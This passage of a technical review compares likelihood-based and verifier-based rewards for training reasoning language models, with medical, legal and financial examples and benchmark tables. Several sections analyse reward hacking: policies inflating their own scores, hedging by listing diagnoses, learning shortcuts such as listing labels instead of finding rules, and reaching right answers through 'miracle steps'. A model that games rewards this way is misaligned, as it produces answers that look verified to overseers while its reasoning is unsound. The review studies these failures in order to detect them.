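Zhou and colleagues tested adding equivalent reference answers to VeriFree. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems with a rule-based checker. They then had it answer the same problems and kept the answers that the checker accepted, which gave them several correct forms of each answer. Next, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on either the original dataset or the extended one. The extra answers slightly improved results on four mathematics tests, and Zhou and colleagues call using a single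 reference answer a minor limitation.

This is reassuring for mathematics, where a short answer usually has only a few common forms, but less so for diagnoses or legal conclusions, which people can phrase in many more ways. The experiment also used a rule-based checker to find the equivalent answers, and the likelihood reward is most useful where no such checker exists. In those cases, a language model could write the alternatives just once, before training, and people could check a sample of them.

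### A bonus for departing from the reference

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, take a less direct approach. They keep the mean probability from RLPR as the main score and add a small bonus when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the expert's. Let $r(y^*)$ be the mean token probability of the reference answer after the trace, and $r(y)$ that of the answer the policy wrote. The reward is

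$$R = \alpha\, r(y^*) + \beta\, \Delta \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big\{\Delta \leq \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\Big\}, \qquad \Delta = \max\big(0,\; r(y^*) - r(y)\big)$$

with $\alpha = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$ by default. The idea is that if the trace makes both answers likely, they probably agree, so the policy can safely explore the alternative. The limit on $\Delta$ rises with $r(y^*)$, which allows more exploration once the policy can predict the expert's answer well.

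The bonus doesn't help the troponin trace, because "heart attack" is much more probable than "myocardial infarction" after that trace, so $\Delta$ is zero. The formula rewards answers slightly less likely than the expert's, but rewording is mainly a problem when a correct alternative is more likely. The formula also doesn't compare meanings, so a wrong diagnosis can earn the bonus if it is nearly as probable as the right one after a trace.

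The bonus is also very small, at most a thousandth of the score for the reference answer. If $r(y^*)$ is 0.80, the limit is 0.08, so the bonus is at most 0.0008. The bonus can affect training mainly when the attempts at a question have almost identical scores, because GRPO then magnifies the small differences between them.

The reported results are nonetheless much better than RLPR's. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average over seven tests of logic, coding and writing rose from 37.0% to 46.5%. The average over six tests of knowledge, mathematics and science rose from 50.0% to 51.3%, though nearly all of that gain came from the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems.

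For three of the tests, Huang, Lin and colleagues also give results without the bonus and with a fixed limit on $\Delta$.

| Training | Logic puzzles in English | Coding (HumanEval+) | Writing (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| DARL without the bonus | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| DARL with a fixed limit | 43.0 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| DARL | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 |

DARL averages 9.8 points more than RLPR on these tests, but it is still 6.4 points ahead without the bonus, so that part of the lead must come from some other difference between the two training runs. The bonus accounts for about 3.4 points, and with it DARL solves nine more of the 164 coding problems. Raising $\beta$ to 0.05 lowered the average by 2.4 points, and raising it further to 0.10 recovered about one point. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between runs may explain part of the gain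 from the bonus.

The researchers also tested directly whether DARL makes a policy more likely to use other wordings. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the reference answers and then checked 2,000 of the rewrites by hand, all of which kept the original meaning. As training progressed, DARL gave both the rewrites and the original answers a higher likelihood than RLPR did. We therefore can't tell whether it moved probability from the expert's wording to the alternatives or made all correct answers more likely.

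### When the policy is its own scorer

VeriFree and Piao and Park's GeneralThinker both use the current policy to score its own traces, so training changes the scorer along with the traces. If the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the traces may have improved, or the policy may have become more likely to give the expert's answer after any trace, which the answer term is meant to encourage.

Two features of the method limit the damage. The same weights score every attempt in a group, so the baseline cancels any increase that all the attempts share. The product of the token probabilities is also the policy's chance of writing the reference answer, so the policy can't raise it without becoming more likely to answer that question correctly. The policy can still do this by memorising the answers to the training questions. Other scores have weaker protection. For example, the mean probability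 can rise because the policy has learned to predict the ordinary words in the expert's sentence.

There is some evidence that the score remains meaningful during training. When Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with VeriFree, the average probability of the reference answers correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But both would normally rise over a successful training run, so a high correlation doesn't show that one is a good measure of the other. Tang and colleagues also found that JEPO's objective and accuracy generally rose together on MATH, but in one run, accuracy on the training questions fell slightly as training continued. They suggest this happened because JEPO's objective differs from the algebraic match they used to measure accuracy.

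The clearest case of a score rising without better reasoning is in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' proof experiments. The policies got better at predicting the experts' proofs while their own reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The log reward worked as designed, since the reference answers did become more probable, but anyone who looked only at the reward could have mistaken this for better reasoning.

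Freezing the scorer would prevent training from changing it, but the policy could still learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, as it can with a separate verifier. A frozen scorer may also misjudge traces unlike any that the original model would have written. Liu and colleagues use the term "curse of proxy" for the general problem of a policy learning to exploit any mismatch between the score and good reasoning. As described earlier, NOVER's traces became either garbled or almost empty when its scorer didn't keep up with the policy, and moving the scorer slowly towards the policy prevented most of these failures.

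That result favours an updated scorer over a frozen one, but it comes from a single method with an unusual length adjustment. The researchers also tracked these test runs by response length, which reveals a collapse but not a gradual drift in what the scorer rewards. I have not found a direct comparison of accuracy with a frozen, a slowly updated and a fully current scorer.

### Listing every possible diagnosis

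A policy might also raise its score by naming several possible answers. Suppose it considers the patient equally likely to have a myocardial infarction, pericarditis or a tear in the aorta. It could pick one and argue for it, which might give the reference answer a probability of 0.9 if the choice is right and 0.02 if it is wrong. Or it could end its trace with a list of all three, which might give each a probability of one third. The table shows the average reward for each strategy.

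| Score | Picks one diagnosis | Lists all three |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Log | −2.64 | −1.10 |

With the product, the two strategies earn about the same. With the log, the list does much better because it avoids the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. A trace that supports the right diagnosis still earns the most, at −0.11, so the log reward favors committing to the answer if the policy can work it out. But when the policy is unsure, the log reward favors hedging. This fits the lower accuracy of log-trained models when they sample their answers, although they could also become less certain without writing lists.

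Naming the expert's exact term could help in another way, because language models often repeat words they have already written. If the troponin trace added "also called a myocardial infarction", the reference answer would probably become more likely. This addition would be harmless and would even reduce the rewording problem. But a trace that mentioned the term only to dismiss it might also make the term more likely.

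I have found no test of whether trained policies learn to list candidate answers or add likely terms. One could count the candidates named in traces before and after training, then remove the extra names to see how much the score falls. A separate model could also score the same traces. Yu and colleagues found that even a 0.5-billion-parameter model's probabilities could separate right answers from wrong ones, so this check needn't take much compute. If the policy's own score kept rising while the separate model's stayed flat, the improvement would probably be in the scorer rather than the reasoning.

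## How the two methods compare, and their use in medicine, law and science

A policy can fool a verifier, and the probability of the expert's answer depends on how the expert worded it. A few researchers have trained the same model with both kinds of reward, and their test scores give some idea of how much these weaknesses matter in practice.

### VeriFree against a small verifier

Zhou and colleagues made the closest comparison. They kept the other settings the same and trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many fields, once with VeriFree and once with the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that Ma and colleagues built. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro, on the graduate-level tests SuperGPQA and GPQA, and on average across six mathematics tests.

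| Model and training | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 33.3 | 17.4 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| 1.7B, verifier | 47.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, VeriFree | 46.9 | 24.8 | 30.3 | 39.8 |
| 4B, untrained | 47.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 45.1 |
| 4B, verifier | 63.0 | 34.3 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| 4B, VeriFree | 63.5 | 35.1 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 8B, untrained | 59.8 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
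| 8B, verifier | 65.9 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| 8B, VeriFree | 67.2 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 57.6 |

On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, the two methods are never more than 1.3 points apart, while either one improves the untrained model by 6 to 16 points. VeriFree does slightly better relative to the verifier as the model grows, possibly because its scorer is the policy itself, which grows too, while the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters in every run. But these appear to be single training runs, so a gap of about a point could be chance. On GPQA, the six-point gap for the smallest model is a difference of only twelve questions out of 198.

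In mathematics, the model trained with the verifier scores higher at the smallest size, and the one trained with VeriFree scores higher at the other two. More than half of VeriFree's lead at 4 billion parameters comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model trained with the verifier scored 72.5% on it, below both the untrained model (73.1%) and the smaller model trained with the verifier (81.7%), so something probably went wrong in that training run or in the marking of its answers.

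The set-up favored VeriFree in two ways. Every reference answer had fewer than seven tokens, and the product of probabilities works best on short answers. The verifier was also the weak one that had ruined a policy in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment with complicated answers. A strong judge or longer answers might have reversed the result.

On MMLU-Pro, the 4B and 8B VeriFree models also used about a third more tokens per response than their counterparts trained with the verifier. The two 1.7B models gave responses of about the same length and scored the same. Longer reasoning may therefore explain part of VeriFree's lead, and it makes the trained model more expensive to run.

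Zhou and colleagues also compare their models with Qwen3's official post-trained versions in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Their 8B model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, and the official one scored 66.9%. However, every model was limited to 8,192 tokens per response. The thinking models averaged about 7,800 tokens on the 2024 AIME, so the limit must have cut off many responses before they reached an answer. The effect was probably smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the 8B thinking model averaged about 4,000 tokens.

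### RLPR, General-Reasoner and a plain rule

Yu and colleagues compare RLPR, VeriFree and General-Reasoner in one table. Ma and colleagues trained General-Reasoner with their verifier. All three models start from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The last column below averages seven tests, including the four shown.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | TheoremQA | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
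| None | 45.3 | 32.4 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 53.8 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 55.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Rule-based checker | 55.1 | 36.2 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 56.0 | 37.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 53.6 |

Here the verifier scores 2.6 points higher than VeriFree, the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' result at 8 billion parameters. This comparison is looser, though, because General-Reasoner is a finished model that Ma and colleagues trained on their own, larger dataset, which includes mathematics. Yu and colleagues reproduced VeriFree with its official code, and in a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model they found it sensitive to the wording of the prompt. With one of three prompts, VeriFree scored 8 points lower after 400 steps, while RLPR did about equally well with all three. That prompt was VeriFree's own, although it had worked better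 than RLPR's prompt in the 7-billion-parameter comparison. Some of VeriFree's deficit may come from this sensitivity to the prompt.

Only the last two rows share the same training data, and in them RLPR leads the rule-based checker by one point. It led by 0.7 points with Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and by 3.8 with Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The largest gap for Llama, 8.3 points, was on held-out questions from the same collection as the training data.

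Ma and colleagues found that a trained verifier did only modestly better than a plain rule, even though rules reject many correct answers. When they trained a 4B model for 120 steps with each, the verifier led by 2 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.5 on GPQA and 0.4 on both SuperGPQA and mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, the run with rules stalled after about 60 steps, while the run with the verifier kept improving. A rule still gives a useful signal on numerical questions, and the policy can learn to write its answers in a form the rule accepts. On data with short answers, the choice among these rewards seems to matter much less than whether the model trains at all.

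### What each method costs

A judge occupies hardware throughout training. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), a study of reasoning about court cases, used four A100 processors to train the policy and another four to run the judge, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. VeriFree needs no second model. Zhou and colleagues also leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so they don't have to keep a frozen copy in memory. They trained each model on one machine with eight H100 processors. Ma and colleagues used four such machines for about two days for their 4B and 7B models and four days for their 14B models. These totals don't show how much computing the verifier added, because the runs also differed in length and batch size. Removing a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters probably reduces computing modestly, but the reduction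 would be large for a judge several times the size of the policy.

The likelihood methods are more selective about data. Zhou and colleagues started from Ma and colleagues' collection of about 230,000 questions and kept about a quarter, after removing those with long answers and having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct filter out poor ones. Yu and colleagues set no length limit, but they removed the mathematics questions and had GPT-4.1 discard the easy ones, which left 77,000. Both teams still relied on a large model, but only once, before training.

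### Large gains in mathematics, small ones in law

The results differ greatly between fields, which the averages don't show. The next table gives Zhou and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results by field. Each cell lists the model's accuracy before training, after training with the verifier, and after training with VeriFree, in that order.

| Field | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.9 / 64.4 / 64.1 | 67.1 / 81.3 / 82.2 | 75.0 / 81.8 / 85.3 |
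| Chemistry | 32.2 / 52.7 / 51.7 | 55.5 / 69.7 / 70.1 | 66.2 / 71.1 / 73.5 |
| Economics | 45.7 / 55.2 / 53.1 | 52.7 / 73.1 / 71.7 | 69.0 / 74.2 / 74.8 |
| Health | 33.5 / 41.2 / 39.7 | 43.6 / 62.8 / 59.2 | 60.4 / 64.9 / 64.3 |
| Law | 17.3 / 18.7 / 20.0 | 22.5 / 29.1 / 30.7 | 31.4 / 35.4 / 37.3 |

At the smallest size, VeriFree added 25 points in mathematics and fewer than 3 in law. The difference was smaller in the larger models, with gains of 15 points in mathematics and 8 in law at 4B, and 10 and 6 at 8B. But the larger models had less room to improve in mathematics. VeriFree removed 41% to 46% of the untrained model's errors in mathematics at every size, and only 3% to 11% in law. Ma and colleagues' four models also gained more in mathematics (9 to 17 points) than in law (3 to 8). The gap was narrower on SuperGPQA, where VeriFree added 4 to 8 points in law and 9 to 11 in science.

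Small models probably score lower in law than in mathematics because many law questions depend on a rule or precedent that the model has never learned and can't work out by reasoning. A mathematics problem usually contains what the model needs, so writing out the steps helps more. The official Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, also scored lower in law (21.9%) than in mathematics (76.4%), so the difference doesn't seem to come from either reward.

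Reasoning skills also carry over between fields. When Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data, VeriFree still improved the model's mathematics. Yu and colleagues also trained without mathematics, and RLPR raised the MATH-500 score from 63.0% to 78.0%. Ma and colleagues trained a 7B model on mathematics alone, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 47.7% to 56.9%, compared with 58.9% for the model trained on all fields. So a developer could have achieved most of the gain on MMLU-Pro with questions that a program can check. Training on other fields mattered more on SuperGPQA, where the score rose from 26.7% to 29.8% with mathematics alone and to 34.2% with all fields.

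The broad training sets may not contain much professional reasoning. In one of Zhou and colleagues' chemistry examples, the model has to name the hazard class for a black-and-white label with a skull and crossbones, and the reference answer is "Class 6". The model explains the two divisions of that class and answers correctly, but the question mainly tests memory. A good answer could also easily miss the reference wording, because "Division 6.1", the division for toxic substances, would have been more precise.

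Neither reward has a clear advantage in any field. In law, VeriFree scored higher than the verifier at all three model sizes on both tests, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. In health and medicine, the verifier scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by up to 3.6 points. Medical conditions often have several names, which should hurt VeriFree because its reward depends on exact wording, but differences of this size could also be due to chance.

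### Judges in medical training

Developers of medical models often avoid the problem by training on examination questions with fixed options. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) cites five studies that use closed-ended questions and check the answers directly. The first training stage of *Fleming-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, also relies on answers that a program can extract and check. According to the Fleming-R1 paper, however, a reward for the final answer gives only weak information about where the reasoning failed, for example through a dosing error or a departure from a guideline.

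Open-ended questions need a more flexible check than exact match. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 2024 model called HuatuoGPT-o1 used a medical verifier first to guide a search for good reasoning and then to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *CURE-Med* (2026) trains a model to answer medical questions in several languages. It uses exact match for closed-ended questions. For open-ended ones, GPT-4.1 compares the model's answer with the reference and returns a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 gives partial credit for a correct conclusion reached through clinically valid reasoning, so the reward depends partly on the reasoning. A judge that compares meaning might also accept a correct answer in the wrong language, and a separate part of the reward checks the language.

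*MedUPS* (2026) divides the judge's verdict into parts. It deals with uncommon cases, and the reference is what happened next in the case, such as a test, a decision or a diagnosis. The judge, DeepSeek-Chat, gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities: whether the answer is correct, whether it is as specific as the reference, whether the visible part of the case supports it, and whether it is complete. The reward is

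$$R = \frac{1}{14}\big(3 s_{\text{corr}} + s_{\text{spec}} + 2 s_{\text{ground}} + s_{\text{comp}}\big)$$

In the clinical example, "heart attack" could get full marks and a reward of 1. "Acute coronary syndrome" might get 1 for correctness, 1 for specificity, and 2 each for completeness and support in the case, for a reward of 0.71. "Pericarditis" would get 0 for correctness and completeness, but perhaps 2 for specificity and 1 for support, because the electrocardiogram is partly consistent with it, for a reward of 0.29. These rewards give partial credit, whereas Su and colleagues' soft reward reflects the verifier's confidence. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when no attempt is fully correct, but the policy may learn to prefer vague answers. The researchers chose the weights in advance and didn't test others.

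*Med-R³* (2025) trains a model to look up medical documents as it reasons. It rewards the model both for reaching an answer that means the same as the reference answer and for reasoning in a way that resembles what a proprietary model wrote earlier. It measures this resemblance by overall meaning and by the medical concepts and relations mentioned. The researchers justify rewarding resemblance by the nature of clinical decisions, but doing so has the same drawback as imitation.

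For some medical questions, no single conclusion can serve as the reference, because a response can be partly correct, leave something out or contain one dangerous error. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) replace the reference with a list of criteria. Three different language models each propose criteria for a question, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support in substance. When every attempt at a question gets the same reward, a judge compares the responses in pairs, and its preference counts only if it stays the same when their order is reversed. Two medical experts, who didn't know which method had produced which list, rated these criteria as more clinically relevant than those from a single model. Among the open models they tested, Zhu and colleagues' model ranked first on six of nine benchmarks.

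However, dropping the expert's answer can lower a model's score. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a policy scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical test, when the criteria were written without reference answers and 35.9 with them. Weak judges are a problem here too. In another study, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training.

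*Baichuan-M2* (2025), the Chinese company Baichuan's technical report on its medical model, describes moving from verifiers that check the model's answers against stored ones to a system that simulates clinical encounters for the model to practise in. All of these medical projects base the reward on programs or judges rather than on the probability of the expert's answer. This is consistent with the likelihood reward's trouble with reworded answers.

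### Court decisions and markets

In law, a study with legal issue trees found that a model rewarded for the quality of its reasoning predicted the court's final order correctly more often than a model rewarded for the prediction itself. The second model received a reward of 10 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A language model judged both.

This result differs from the pattern in mathematics, where a reward for the right answer usually did at least as well as rewards for good reasoning. The number of possible outcomes may explain the difference. A wrong argument rarely leads to the right number in a mathematics problem, but a model can often guess whether a court will grant or dismiss a claim, so a correct order is weak evidence of a sound argument. The reasoning reward also took more computing time (41.6 hours against 18.6), so the results might be closer if both methods had the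 same amount. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that answer-only rewards work best when the answer is hard to guess.

*Unilaw-R1* (2025) mixes the two kinds of reward in a single judgment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rates the policy's reasoning on its logic, legal validity and agreement with the expected outcome. Rating legal validity requires knowledge of the law, which makes it much harder than checking whether two conclusions match. Small models do poorly on legal tests, so a 7B judge may well approve arguments that sound right but are wrong.

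*LegalΔ* (2025) applies a version of the likelihood approach to law. It rewards the information that the policy gains by reasoning, compared with answering directly, which resembles the subtraction in RLPR. It also uses conventional rewards for correct answers. The paper reports that the trained model is more confident and puts more emphasis on legally relevant words. Higher confidence is weak evidence of better reasoning because the reward directly encourages it.

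In finance, the reference can be the market outcome, which eventually shows whether a decision paid off, instead of an expert's answer. *Trade-R1* (2026) points out that this outcome is easy to verify but partly random. A policy rewarded for returns can learn to favour past winners and make up reasons afterwards. To prevent this, the method checks whether the evidence, reasoning and decision agree before counting the market outcome towards the reward. An expert's conclusion would be a less noisy target, but it would carry over the expert's mistakes.

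### The same model, marked three ways

Comparing scores across papers is risky, even for the same model. All three research teams tested General-Reasoner's 7B version and got widely different results on some tests.

| Test | Ma and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.9 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| GPQA | 38.8 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
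| GSM8K | 92.7 | 81.7 | – |
| TheoremQA | 45.3 | – | 52.1 |
| Minerva | 54.0 | 23.5 | 51.7 |

The 30-point range on Minerva is larger than any difference between the training methods. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the mathematics answers, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for Minerva and TheoremQA, and Zhou and colleagues used the rule-based Math-Verify. Math-Verify probably rejected many correct answers. It gave VeriFree's 8B model 30.5% on Minerva, below the untrained model's 38.2%. That apparent decline may also come from how the answers were written. Sampling adds some variation too, since Yu and colleagues drew answers at random while Zhou and colleagues mostly took the most probable ones.

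Untrained models are especially hard to measure. Zhou and colleagues report a score of 47.2% on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3-4B-Base, while Ma and colleagues report 51.6%. After training with the same verifier, both teams report about 63%, so the gain from training is 16 points in the first paper and 11 in the second. The untrained 1.7B model scored 17.7% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. These methods partly teach models to finish a response in the expected format.

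### What multiple choice leaves out

Zhou and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and GPQA because multiple-choice tests are easy to mark. But the two rewards differ mainly in how they treat other wordings of a correct answer, and a test answered with a letter can't show whether a model has learned only the expert's wording. In Yu and colleagues' table, VeriFree, General-Reasoner and RLPR are within about 2 points of one another on MMLU-Pro and 1 point on GPQA. They are about 8 points apart on TheoremQA and Minerva, where the model mostly has to answer in its own words or figures. The options also make questions easier, as Aggarwal and colleagues showed by removing them. A multiple-choice law score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could write the conclusion of a legal opinion.

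### Gains without correct answers

A rise in test scores doesn't prove that the model learned from the reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

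Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. Training may only strengthen the model's existing habit of solving problems in the style of computer code. The model may also have seen the test questions before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that strong models from other families can also benefit from random rewards.

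The main comparisons use general Qwen models, not the mathematics version, so these figures may not apply directly. Yet Yu and colleagues' table gives a similar reason for caution. It includes TTRL, which uses no reference answers and rewards the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. TTRL averaged 50.4%, above VeriFree's 49.4%. It was trained on the problems in MATH-500, one of the seven tests, but with that test excluded, its average still rose by 7.8 points, compared with 12.3 for RLPR. Much of the improvement from any of these methods may therefore come from making the model more consistent, not from the expert's conclusions.

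Most of the evidence also comes from one family of models. Gupta and Joshi count 44 of 46 policy-training studies that used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. RLPR's gains of 6 to 7 points on Llama and Gemma are therefore important, though smaller than its gain on Qwen. Nobody knows whether the two rewards would still perform almost equally well with much larger models. A stronger policy's likelihoods should better reflect whether its reasoning supports the expert's answer, which would help the likelihood reward, and the policy may also be better at finding a verifier's faults.

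## Right answers from bad reasoning, and wrong or disputed references

A verifier and a likelihood reward both score reasoning only against the expert's conclusion, so a bad argument that reaches it earns the full reward. If that conclusion is wrong, or other experts would dispute it, even a reward that measures agreement with it perfectly will discourage good answers.

### A volume of 32 from a flat square

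*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) includes an example. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on checked answers.) The problem is to find the volume of the region where $|x+y+z| + |x+y-z| \leq 8$ and no coordinate is negative. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters treated the region as a flat square, gave two of its corners negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256 and multiplied it by 1/8. This gave the right answer, 32, so the attempt counted as correct.

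Multiple choice makes such luck more likely. In a physics question from *ContextRL* (2026), a picture shows two magnets with their south poles facing each other. The model wrongly concludes that they attract but still picks the right option. Errors can also cancel out. In the clinical example, a policy might misread the troponin result as normal and also treat a normal result as a sign of a heart attack. A likelihood reward can't detect this either, because a trace that ends in "so this is a myocardial infarction" makes the reference answer probable however the policy got there.

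### How often a rewarded trace is a guess

Take a question with four plausible answers. A guess is right 25% of the time. Sound reasoning is right 60% of the time, since even a careful argument can lack a fact it needs. If a share $g$ of the policy's traces are guesses, the share of guesses among the rewarded traces is

$$P(\text{guess} \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{0.25\,g}{0.25\,g + 0.60\,(1-g)}$$

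The table also gives the average advantage of each kind of trace, using the group baseline without dividing by the spread.

| Traces that guess | Rewarded traces that are guesses | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | +0.035 | −0.315 |
| 30% | 15% | +0.105 | −0.245 |
| 50% | 29% | +0.175 | −0.175 |
| 70% | 49% | +0.245 | −0.105 |
| 90% | 79% | +0.315 | −0.035 |

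When the policy guesses half the time, nearly three in ten rewards go to guesses. But three out of four guesses fail and get a negative advantage, so on average training still moves the policy away from guessing.

That depends on the gap between 60% and 25%. Suppose courts dismiss 70% of a certain kind of claim, and a policy that works through the law predicts the outcome correctly 60% of the time. A policy that always answers "dismissed" without reading the case will be correct 70% of the time, so training will favour it.

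### Why answer rewards can favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this calculation into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after a sound trace, $\beta$ the chance after a flawed one, and $p_c$ the share of traces that are sound. For a large group of attempts under GRPO, the average advantages are

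$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training makes sound traces more common, although the reward never looks at them.

The formula resembles the one for a verifier that makes random errors because checking the answer is a noisy test of the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive. The test has a false positive rate of $\beta$ and a false negative rate of $1-\alpha$, so its Youden's index is $\alpha - \beta$, or 0.35 in the example.

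The argument is weaker for shortcuts than for luck, which is random, because a policy can learn to repeat a shortcut. The theorem treats all flawed traces alike, but training reinforces any kind of trace that succeeds more often than the group average. That average is 0.425 in the middle row of the table, so a shortcut that works half the time would become more common even as flawed traces as a whole became rarer. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the policy had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. One trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning.

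Their experiments address a dispute about *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is right. Given enough attempts, untrained models often catch up with trained ones, which suggests that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's successes are accidents. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought is also correct. If $D$ of $G$ attempts at a question pass both tests, the estimate is

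$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose four of ten attempts reach the right answer, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. Pass@3 is then 83% and CoT-Pass@3 is 30%.

Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained on checked answers. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged every trace several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained one stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 problems were published after the base model's training data was collected, so it can't have memorised them. The difference was much less clear on two easier collections, and the trained model did no better on Minerva, which includes physics problems with free-form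 answers.

They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of right answers that had sound reasoning. That share rose from the first steps on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, nearly every answer to the easy questions was right, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Training can do little to correct those flaws once every attempt at a question earns the reward.

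### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the flaws that remain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for the right answer, and four annotators examined its solutions that reached the right answer on problems from four mathematics collections. The table lists the flaws they found.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
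|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declaring the rule universal | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right value after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case needed | 18 |
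| Error that doesn't matter | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A solver who tests three cases has some evidence for the rule, and the errors in the last row don't affect the answer. The miracle steps are more worrying because the policy's answer seems to have come from somewhere other than its argument.

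To find out where, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem collection. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had used a miracle step and 63% of problems where its reasoning had other flaws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model partly remembers answers from its initial training, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of shortcut, because a remembered answer can be right after any trace.

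The flaws also occur in much stronger models. The researchers picked 32 problems that their own model had solved at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. On these problems, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the researchers chose problems that tend to produce flawed solutions, the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

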